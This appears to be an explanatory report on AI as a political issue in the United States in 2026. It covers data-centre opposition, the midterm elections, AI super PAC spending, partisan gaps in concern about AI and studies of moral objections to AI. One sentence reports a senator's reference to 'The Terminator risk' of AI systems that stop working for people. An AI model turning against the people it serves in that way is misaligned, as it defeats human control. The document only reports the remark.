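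Support for data centres drops sharply when a pollster mentions higher electricity bills. In an early 2026 Politico poll described by RealClearPolling, 37 percent supported a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that the strongest influence on support was whether people expected a data centre to make their community a better or worse place to live. Participants in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Hearing that data centres help run Netflix and satellite navigation did little to persuade them, since those services already worked.

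Complaints about data centres avoid most of the obstacles that keep extinction off voters' list of priorities. A data centre is close by, a council or a ballot measure can stop it, and worry about its electricity use adds to worry about the cost of living instead of competing with it. The complaints also appeal to both parties. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that candidates on both sides were increasingly running ads against data centres. In Pew's autumn survey, 61 percent of voters disliked officials who supported building them locally and 8 percent liked such officials, though Democrats were more hostile than Republicans.

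Worry about jobs is harder to turn into votes because it has no obvious remedy. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun. When the webinar's moderator asked how policymakers could respond, Mamo said he didn't think a robust set of answers existed yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded it would be hard to establish when automation had caused a job loss. Children's safety offers clearer demands, such as age limits for chatbots. In the October 2025 message test, messages about children did almost as well as those about jobs.

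### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having one built in their community, and that most of these opponents voted Democratic. But most Republicans were also opposed, and they voted overwhelmingly for their own party. The exit polls therefore don't show how many people changed their vote over the issue, since the opponents who voted Democratic might have done so anyway. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground contests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which released the poll, has an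 interest in that conclusion.

The results for individual candidates are also ambiguous. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records favourable to AI. It does not say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, so it is unclear whether those records hurt the losers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. But in Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had changed sides too. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) reports that he paused data centre construction in August, and he still lost.

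Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason magazine suggests that the issue no longer set candidates apart once nearly all of them opposed data centres. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to campaign on it. The party would probably have done well without the issue, since Trump's approval was 30 percent in Pew's autumn survey. Data centres may have decided some close races, but the evidence doesn't show which ones.

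Campaign groups spent $79 million on AI policy across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A super PAC may spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

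Leading the Future and Public First fought their most expensive contest in June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. Afterwards, Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

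In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, and the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine. These defeats show that money could not guarantee a win, but they don't show that voters were punishing AI companies. Most Republicans supported by Public First also lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans generally.

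### Whether to build a coalition

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to ally with voters who are angry about jobs, children or data centres. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the dispute and favours a broad coalition. It reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of protest.

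Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. He thinks the safety movement can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who have power of their own, such as workers and parents. He traces both their complaints and the fear of extinction to a few billionaires gaining enormous, unchecked power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to take "side roads" to the issue. Transformer adds that the movement has little to lose from this approach, since existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll by Seismic.

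The commentator Anton Leicht expects such a coalition to drop existential risk. He argues that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints becomes an "omnicause", and negotiators could then trade away the provisions on catastrophe, which the fewest members care about. He also thinks popular demands such as a halt to data centres don't necessarily make good policy. A badly run popular campaign, he worries, could damage the movement's best assets, which he considers to be the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Sherman's career gives this worry some support. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

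McCoy can point to 40 victories in 41 midterm votes, far more than any campaign about extinction has achieved. Leicht can reply that those votes restricted buildings, and that a company refused permission in one county may build the same data centre in another without making its AI any safer. Much depends on whether the new allies would support measures that also address catastrophe. At the webinar after the election, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with children but thought there was too little time to go issue by issue. He wanted product liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, and suggested testing before release and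 incident reporting as further safeguards. Leicht's fear would be borne out if the coalition won only local bans and age limits, but if it also won mandatory testing, it would have achieved something the safety movement has struggled to get alone.

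## How the American parties came to differ

AI was not clearly either party's issue in 2026, but Democrats were now more worried about it than Republicans, the reverse of a few years earlier. From 2021, Pew's surveys found more concern among Republicans. In 2023, about 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 and 51 percent, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By September 2026 Democrats were much more concerned on some questions, though not on all.

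### Which side moved

The reversal is clearest on extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. Concern among liberals went from 3 points below that of conservatives to 17 points above it, almost entirely because more liberals became concerned.

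Pew's figures look different. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share of Democrats concerned about AI went from 13 points below the Republican share to 1 point above it, as Republican concern fell 9 points and Democratic concern rose 5. The two results are compatible, because Pew asks about AI in daily life and YouGov asked about the end of humanity. A conservative who got used to chatbots could have become less worried about AI in daily life without changing their mind about whether it could end humanity. Pew's comparison also stops more than a year before YouGov's.

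YouGov's comparison has only two dates, so it can't show when liberals changed their minds. It also groups people by ideology, not party, so a few of the 19 points may come from worried moderates who began to call themselves liberals.

### Surveys that find no gap

In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults found that 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues published the results in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. Another study with data from October 2025, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

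The parties may agree that AI poses a risk but disagree about how serious it is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap between the parties is much smaller when people only have to say whether a danger exists. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of a YouGov survey, reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI will threaten humanity's future.

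But intensity can't be the whole explanation, because the Wisconsin survey measured it too, and 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans chose one of the two highest of its five answers. The parties could still differ on the highest answer, which only a fifth of all respondents chose, because the published party figures combine it with the one below. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the most negative answer separately. In June and July 2026, 22 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative.

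The date of a survey may therefore matter more. The surveys that found no partisan gap came before the warnings of September 2026 and President Trump's response to them, while YouGov's poll came days afterwards. But Fox News had already found a gap in April, when 61 percent of Democratic voters viewed AI unfavourably and 53 percent of Republicans viewed it favourably. At most 47 percent of Republicans can have viewed it unfavourably, so the gap was at least 14 points.

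| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Two highest levels of risk to society | 49% | 47% | +2 |
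| Fox News, April 2026 | Unfavourable opinion of AI | 61% | 47% at most | +14 or more |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the country | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

Wording probably explains much of the rest. Asking for an opinion of AI invites people to take a side, while asking about its impact over ten years makes them think about consequences. Even then, the gap between the parties depends on the consequence. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to expect harm to privacy, and the gap was the same for children's safety online. For jobs it was 16 points, with 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expecting harm.

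### Zaller's account of elite cues

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known explanation of how voters learn what their side thinks in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On most issues, he argued, people don't work out a position for themselves. They pick up messages from politicians and other leaders, and keep the ones that fit their existing loyalties and values. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the product of two other chances:

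P(change) = P(receiving the message) × P(accepting it, once received)

People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message. They are also less likely to accept one that conflicts with their loyalties, because they are better at recognising the conflict, often by noticing who is behind the message. A signal of which side a message belongs to is called an elite cue.

Suppose a Republican president says that fears about AI are a hoax. All the numbers in this table are invented.

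| Attention to politics | Hear the message | Republicans who accept it if they hear it | Republicans who change their mind | Democrats who accept it if they hear it | Democrats who change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 60% | 12% | 40% | 8% |
| Some | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Close | 90% | 60% | 54% | 2% | 2% |

Among Republicans, those who follow politics most closely change their views most. Among Democrats, those who pay moderate attention change most, because those who pay little attention rarely hear the message and those who pay close attention nearly always reject it. If everyone had been worried beforehand, and the three levels of attention were equally common, 68 percent of Republicans and 93 percent of Democrats would still be worried afterwards.

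The model also explains why a new issue can go for years without dividing the parties. Attentive voters in both parties move together when their leaders say much the same thing, and they move apart only when those leaders diverge.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied the years when AI policy had few such cues. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Both parties broadly supported action. The paper identifies four things that can end such agreement: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools proposed, the groups that take part, and the policy area a proposal falls under. For example, an AI bill presented as disaster planning may attract both parties, while the same technology in a consumer protection bill may divide them.

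Early on, supporters of AI laws could choose less contentious areas and call on academics whom both parties trusted. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals moved from gathering information to binding rules. Some of the evidence is weak. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators who were sent the survey took part, and bills that passed are more likely than those that failed to have had bipartisan support.

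### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026, Trump gave Republicans a clear cue on AI risk. He dismissed the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" as a "HOAX" in response to calls for more oversight from Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also said only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

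Trump also tied worry about AI to the Democrats, so even a Republican who knew nothing about AI could immediately tell which side it belonged to. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. His adviser David Sacks had already described the alarm as organised and well funded.

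Within weeks Trump's message was less clear. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he set up an AI task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". So he had stopped treating the danger as imaginary, but he still opposed strict rules.

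Many Republicans in Congress had never agreed that AI risk was a "hoax". More than a dozen told the broadcaster MS NOW they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax", and Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy spoke of "The Terminator risk", meaning AI systems that stop working for people. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI.

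The dissent goes back at least to the summer of 2025, when 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI. Tech Brew (2025) describes a populist wing of the party increasingly at odds with the party's pro-AI supporters in Silicon Valley.

Other Republicans defended the president or tried to soften what he had said. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republican lawmakers who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings but deeply distrusted the largest AI companies. An attentive Republican voter that month could therefore have heard party leaders say the danger was a hoax, was real or was exaggerated. In Zaller's model, conflicting messages from the same side should partly cancel out.

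### How well cues explain the gap

Trump's September posts came too late to explain most of the change. The parties were level in Pew's survey by June 2025, and Fox News found its gap in April 2026. If cues caused those results, they came before the posts. Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking President Biden's order on AI oversight, and he later championed the industry. The fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 fits that timing, but could have begun before he returned to office.

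YouGov's figures on extinction seem at first to contradict the model. A Republican president's message should mainly influence Republicans, yet conservatives' level of worry barely changed while liberals became much more worried. Events may have alarmed everybody, while cues from Trump and his allies offset the effect among conservatives. Alternatively, liberals may have reacted against Trump while conservatives ignored him. The percentages would be the same in either case.

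Independents help to choose between these explanations because neither party's leaders speak for them. In the Fox News poll, 64 percent of independents had an unfavourable opinion of AI, a slightly higher share than among Democrats. In YouGov's September poll, independents were 8 points less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious, but 16 points more likely than Republicans. Republicans are the unusual group on both questions, which suggests that something has held their worry down. This pattern is harder to explain if the gap is mostly Democratic hostility to Trump. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, 57 percent were favourable to AI, compared with 53 percent of Republicans in general, but a sample of 1,001 voters is too small to draw much from a 4-point difference.

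Democrats may also hear more about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 48 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. If much of that was bad news, part of the gap would come from what Zaller calls receiving the message, rather than from party loyalty.

Republicans don't follow President Trump on everything to do with AI. The share who opposed a new data centre in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, although Trump was promoting data centres. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who was surveyed can't explain the rise. People need less help from politicians to form an opinion about a building near their home than about the risk of human extinction.

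### Three other explanations

People often trust the government more when their own party runs it. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats evidently doubted the US government or its regulators, rather than government regulation of AI in general. People who doubt that anyone is supervising a technology have a reason to fear it more.

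But dislike of the party in power can't explain the whole trend. Concern among Democrats in Pew's surveys rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while a Democrat was president, and then by only 5 more points by June 2025. Jacobson and colleagues also note that a study published in 2019, during Trump's first term, found Democrats more supportive of developing AI than Republicans. Perhaps voters did not yet connect AI with Trump.

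Democrats may also dislike AI because they dislike companies that have allied themselves with Trump. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened in the same direction. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

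That contrast is consistent with voters judging AI companies by their relations with the president. But it rests mainly on one exception, Anthropic, which first appeared in the poll in 2026 and so has no earlier score to compare. Anthropic is also better known than its rivals for warning about AI, which may appeal to Democrats regardless of the company's relations with Trump. This explanation also overlaps with Zaller's, because a voter who thinks worse of OpenAI because Trump approves of it is responding to a cue.

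Differences in AI use explain almost none of the 5-point gap between the parties in the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, while 33 and 34 percent had used it many times or almost every day. Among non-users, 54 percent expected a negative impact, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But one more heavy user and one fewer non-user per hundred Republicans would lower the party's negative share by only a quarter of a point.

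Each of these explanations could be true of some voters. The evidence is strongest for a mixture of cues and reactions to whoever governs, and weakest for AI use.

### Experiments with party labels

A party-cue experiment could separate the effect of a message from the effect of its author. Researchers would show everyone the same sentence, such as "Fears that AI will destroy humanity are exaggerated", and tell randomly chosen groups that it came from Trump, a Republican who disagrees with him on AI, or a Democrat, while giving another group no source. If Republicans agreed more when they saw Trump's name, the difference would measure the cue's effect. Political scientists have run many such experiments on other subjects, but published ones on AI risk are hard to find.

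Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead showed voters five statements about AI by well-known people, with the names removed. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Hawley that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Thirty-five percent agreed with Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win, and 21 percent disagreed. Hawley and Sacks are on the same side of politics, so the result suggests that the critical message starts with an advantage when voters don't know who is speaking. However, the statements differ in many ways besides their attitude to AI, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws.

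An experiment on Trump's influence would have worked best before many voters knew his view. Now even respondents who aren't shown his name may think of him. Researchers could avoid this by asking a narrower question on which he has not yet spoken, such as how long a company should test a model before releasing it.

### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, though the majority is larger among Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little, up from 77 and 53 percent in the spring. The Republican increase is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that Republicans were moving toward their president's opposition to regulation. Only 9 percent of them thought the government had done too much.

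The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found a smaller gap when it asked about a particular measure. According to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. In the poll that Cobb County Courier describes, 58 percent of Americans wanted strict regulation, and the researchers were surprised to find no partisan divide. Annenberg's question may exaggerate how far the parties differ on what to do, because people who answer "too little" are judging the government's record as well as asking for rules.

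Voters also had less fixed views on who would handle AI better. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas. Twenty-two percent of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans on immigration. In the Fox News poll, voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 51 to 46 percent, which is within the margin of error.

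Agreement of this kind may not last once voters consider a detailed bill. PsyPost describes research in which people's party tended to predict their stance on regulating technology. Jacobson and colleagues would expect the same, since a voter who wants "more regulation" has not yet had to choose between a federal agency, the right to sue and a tax on automation. Choosing between them raises older arguments about the size of government. So far the parties in Congress have rarely forced voters to make that choice.

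### Other countries

A divide like this does not seem to be universal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right had no significant relation to their support for regulating AI. It also did not affect their choices between hypothetical sets of rules, in which people generally preferred safety to innovation. How risky they thought AI was mattered much more.

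This is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis combines all seven countries, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so a divide in one country could disappear in the average. Left and right also mean different things in Brazil and China. And the survey asked whether AI needs regulation, which most Republicans accept. YouGov found the wide gap between American liberals and conservatives on a different question, whether AI might end humanity.

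## Why scepticism about AI hardens

Some people doubt that AI works, or refuse to use it, for reasons other than party loyalty. Their doubt often begins as a sensible reaction to exaggerated claims. It hardens when new results stop affecting it, either because people never see them or because their objection was never about how well AI works.

### The case for doubting AI's abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. In an influential 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called such a model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by probability without understanding them. According to their argument, the model has learned only which words tend to go together, so its fluency is misleading, because people normally take fluent speech as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. The argument would explain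 why chatbots state invented facts as confidently as true ones. It also suggests that a model should fail on problems unlike anything in its training text.

Sceptics can also point to a poor record of predictions about technology. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk rejects their conclusions but gives examples that support this point. A decade earlier, the conventional wisdom was that automation threatened truck drivers, and economists were urging students to learn coding. Programmers were then among the first to struggle to find work. After ChatGPT's release, some observers predicted immediate devastation in white-collar jobs, but when Mounk wrote, neither widespread disruption nor the promised productivity gains had appeared. A manager whose chatbot pilot saved no money therefore had good reason to distrust the next sales pitch.

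One of Mounk's readers replied with a more technical argument, that language models have no lasting picture of the outside world to check their words against, so they lack common sense and can't handle large programming tasks. The reader also thought the AI business could never be profitable, because an AI company, like a steel mill, has to keep building expensive capacity to sell more, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

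### What the results of 2025 and 2026 changed

The prediction that AI would fail at new problems was wrong. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they can't have copied those solutions from their training text. The claim about programming is also out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers giving the company's model, Claude, a loosely defined problem and leaving it to find the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. It is still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, so sceptics have a better case for doubting that AI can direct its own research than for doubting that it can do research at all.

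Someone can accept all of these results and still deny that a model "really understands" anything. But whether it does matters less than it once seemed to. As Mounk argues, a machine that does in moments what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. He also suggests that matching patterns may make chatbots more like human minds. A programmer replied that people learn little by rote beyond the alphabet and the times tables. Mounk's argument about change doesn't depend on the comparison with human minds, since the effects on work would be the same either way.

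Companies' failed AI projects are weaker evidence against AI's abilities than they appear. Mounk argues that a powerful technology raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it, which can take years. In medicine, he says, AI already rivals the most skilled doctors at many tasks, but strict rules and doctors' own interests have kept practice much the same. This argument is plausible, but people could use it to excuse a delay of any length. It would be more convincing if Mounk said how many years without productivity gains would change his mind.

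Doubts about AI companies' finances are also separate from doubts about the technology. Mounk notes that the internet transformed the economy even though many internet companies were wildly overvalued before the crash of 2000. Investors could likewise be paying far too much for AI companies whose products work well.

Several common complaints about AI apply even when it works well. A hiring program can become better at predicting whom an employer would choose while still reproducing that employer's prejudices. More useful systems attract more use, which can raise total energy consumption even if each answer takes less electricity. A company also gains power as the AI it controls becomes more capable. The two most common fears in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 also make more sense if AI works well. Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent feared job loss and 56 percent feared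 cognitive dependency (relying on AI to do one's thinking).

Mounk sometimes treats such complaints as denial. His main example is an essay in *The New Yorker* by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. But in the passage he quotes, she also complains that AI disguises bias as neutrality and that frequent users become lonelier and more dependent on it. She may be wrong, but a list of AI's achievements wouldn't show that. She seems more averse to AI than sceptical of its capabilities.

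### When opposition becomes a moral conviction

Ramezani et al. (2026) define moralisation as the process by which concepts, practices and entities "gain moral attributes over time". They traced more than 20,000 concepts through 150 years of American texts and found moralisation in subjects as different as diseases and world leaders.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, examines moralisation in attitudes to AI across four studies. One study found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralised AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms. This is weak evidence of ordinary people's convictions, since a headline about a deepfake fraud may use moral language to condemn the fraudster rather than the technology.

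The surveys are better evidence. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, and between 6 and 44 percent opposed each one outright. The researchers then looked for three signs that an opponent's objection was moral:

- Consequence insensitivity means that the person would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small.
- Quantity insensitivity means that the amount makes no difference, so that one AI-generated picture is as wrong as a thousand.
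- Universalism means that the person thinks the practice is wrong everywhere, including in places where most people accept it.

Most opponents showed these signs. If that was true for every use, moral opponents made up at least 3 percent of Americans for the least unpopular use and at least 22 percent for the most unpopular. An early version of the paper suggests some exceptions, because most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal work, but not for the fourth use it covered.

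Answers to these questions may exaggerate how fixed people's views are. People can easily tell a researcher that nothing would change their minds, especially if they don't believe the imagined benefits will ever arrive. Some opponents may also have taken "beneficial" to mean "beneficial to the companies". To test this, researchers would have to show opponents real evidence of a benefit they care about and then ask again.

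The researchers also found that one underlying factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the different uses. Researchers can't observe such a factor directly, so they infer it from answers that rise and fall together. If people who strongly object to AI art also tend to object to AI companions and AI legal advice, although the three have different risks, a general attitude to AI would explain this more simply than three separate judgements. The researchers conclude that this general attitude is a moral sentiment.

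The pattern alone doesn't show that the shared attitude is moral in origin. Distrust of AI companies, or the general dislike that the affect heuristic describes, could also make someone object to all three. A single factor is also compatible with people judging some uses more harshly than others. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers can predict which applications the public will find morally unacceptable. One person may object to every use more strongly than her neighbour does, while both mind AI companions much more than AI spam filters. The single factor describes the difference between the two people, and the gap between 6 and 44 percent shows how much the particular use matters.

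People with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. In Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht concludes from the four studies that "moralization makes a person ignore evidence". The studies show only that moral conviction often goes together with a stated refusal to reconsider, not that the conviction caused the refusal. The practical reasons may also be sincere. A person can think it wrong to train AI on artists' work without permission and also believe that the resulting pictures are bad.

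### Moral conviction and later use of AI

For the fourth study, the researchers invited earlier survey participants back 75 and 573 days later to do a task where using AI was to their advantage. Another version of the paper describes it as a grading task. AI use was 42 percent lower for each standard deviation higher a person had scored on moralisation in the earlier survey. If someone with an average score used AI ten times, someone one standard deviation above average (normally higher than about 84 percent of people) would use it about six times.

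The researchers recorded the moral conviction scores months before the task, so what people did in the task can't have caused the scores. But the order doesn't prove that moral conviction caused people to use AI less. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators might come to think AI immoral, distrust its makers and have little practice with it, and any of the three could keep her from using it to grade essays. People who already refused to use AI may also have formed a moral conviction to justify the habit.

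Even if the conviction was the cause, the result doesn't show that these people were irrational. A vegetarian who turns down a free steak also gives up a benefit. The 42 percent figure is good evidence that people mean what they say about AI, because they gave up a benefit by refusing it.

### When a moral objection is reasonable

Most people have some convictions that don't depend on results. Someone who refuses to read a friend's diary won't change her mind on hearing that it is very interesting. Whether an objection depends on consequences is therefore a poor test of whether it is mistaken, and several objections to AI have a similar form.

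Some objections to AI concern what a purchase supports. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, compares preferring "human-made" work to buying fair-trade coffee or union-made goods. The buyer wants the money to go to artists and not to large technology companies, so better AI pictures don't remove the objection.

Some objections to AI concern decisions that ought to weigh on someone's conscience. According to *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), handing such a decision to a machine that feels nothing "seems like cheating", and it lets the people who run the machine avoid guilt by blaming the program. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes about whom to dismiss or refuse a loan, but still nobody would have felt the weight of the decision. People may also object to chatbots designed to act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner on grounds of human dignity, the subject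 of *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025). Technical progress won't answer that objection either, and a more convincing imitation of a friend might strengthen it.

In the introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), Inzlicht explains that Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how moralisation works. Inzlicht also stresses that the people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud they are.

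A person can reasonably decide that using AI is wrong and never reopen the question. But whether AI can find flaws in software or do an accountant's job is a question of fact, and moral disapproval doesn't help answer it. Opponents who let their moral judgement settle the factual question may come to believe that AI is both immoral and useless, and so see little reason to worry about catastrophe.

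### Whether refusing AI leaves people with outdated impressions

The moral and factual judgements could also reinforce each other. Someone who objects to AI doesn't use it, so they keep judging it by a chatbot they tried in 2023 or by headlines about its mistakes. This makes AI seem not worth trying, which makes it easier to keep avoiding it.

Social pressure could strengthen this loop. In four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that participants judged people who used AI for a task to have worse moral character than people who did the task without it. Anyone whose friends feel this way has a reason to avoid AI, or to use it without telling them. The friends then hear less about what it can do.

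Contact with AI may not be enough to stop scepticism from hardening. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people read justifications for various choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whoever had actually written them. Yet they showed no overall preference for the human-written ones, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred the AI's. So prejudice against the source lowered their agreement but did not stop them from recognising a good argument.

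No study cited here follows the same people through the whole loop, and other evidence suggests that the loop can't explain most dislike of AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56 percent of adults, and 76 percent of those under 30, had used AI tools. But young adults are also more negative about AI than older adults, so many of them must have formed their low opinion while using it. Many non-users may simply have had no need for it.

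A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen non-users could test whether outdated impressions of AI sustain moral objections to it. The trial would need to measure participants' moral convictions separately from their beliefs about AI's abilities. If only the beliefs changed, something other than outdated impressions would be sustaining the objections. However, committed opponents, who are the most important people to include, might refuse to take part.

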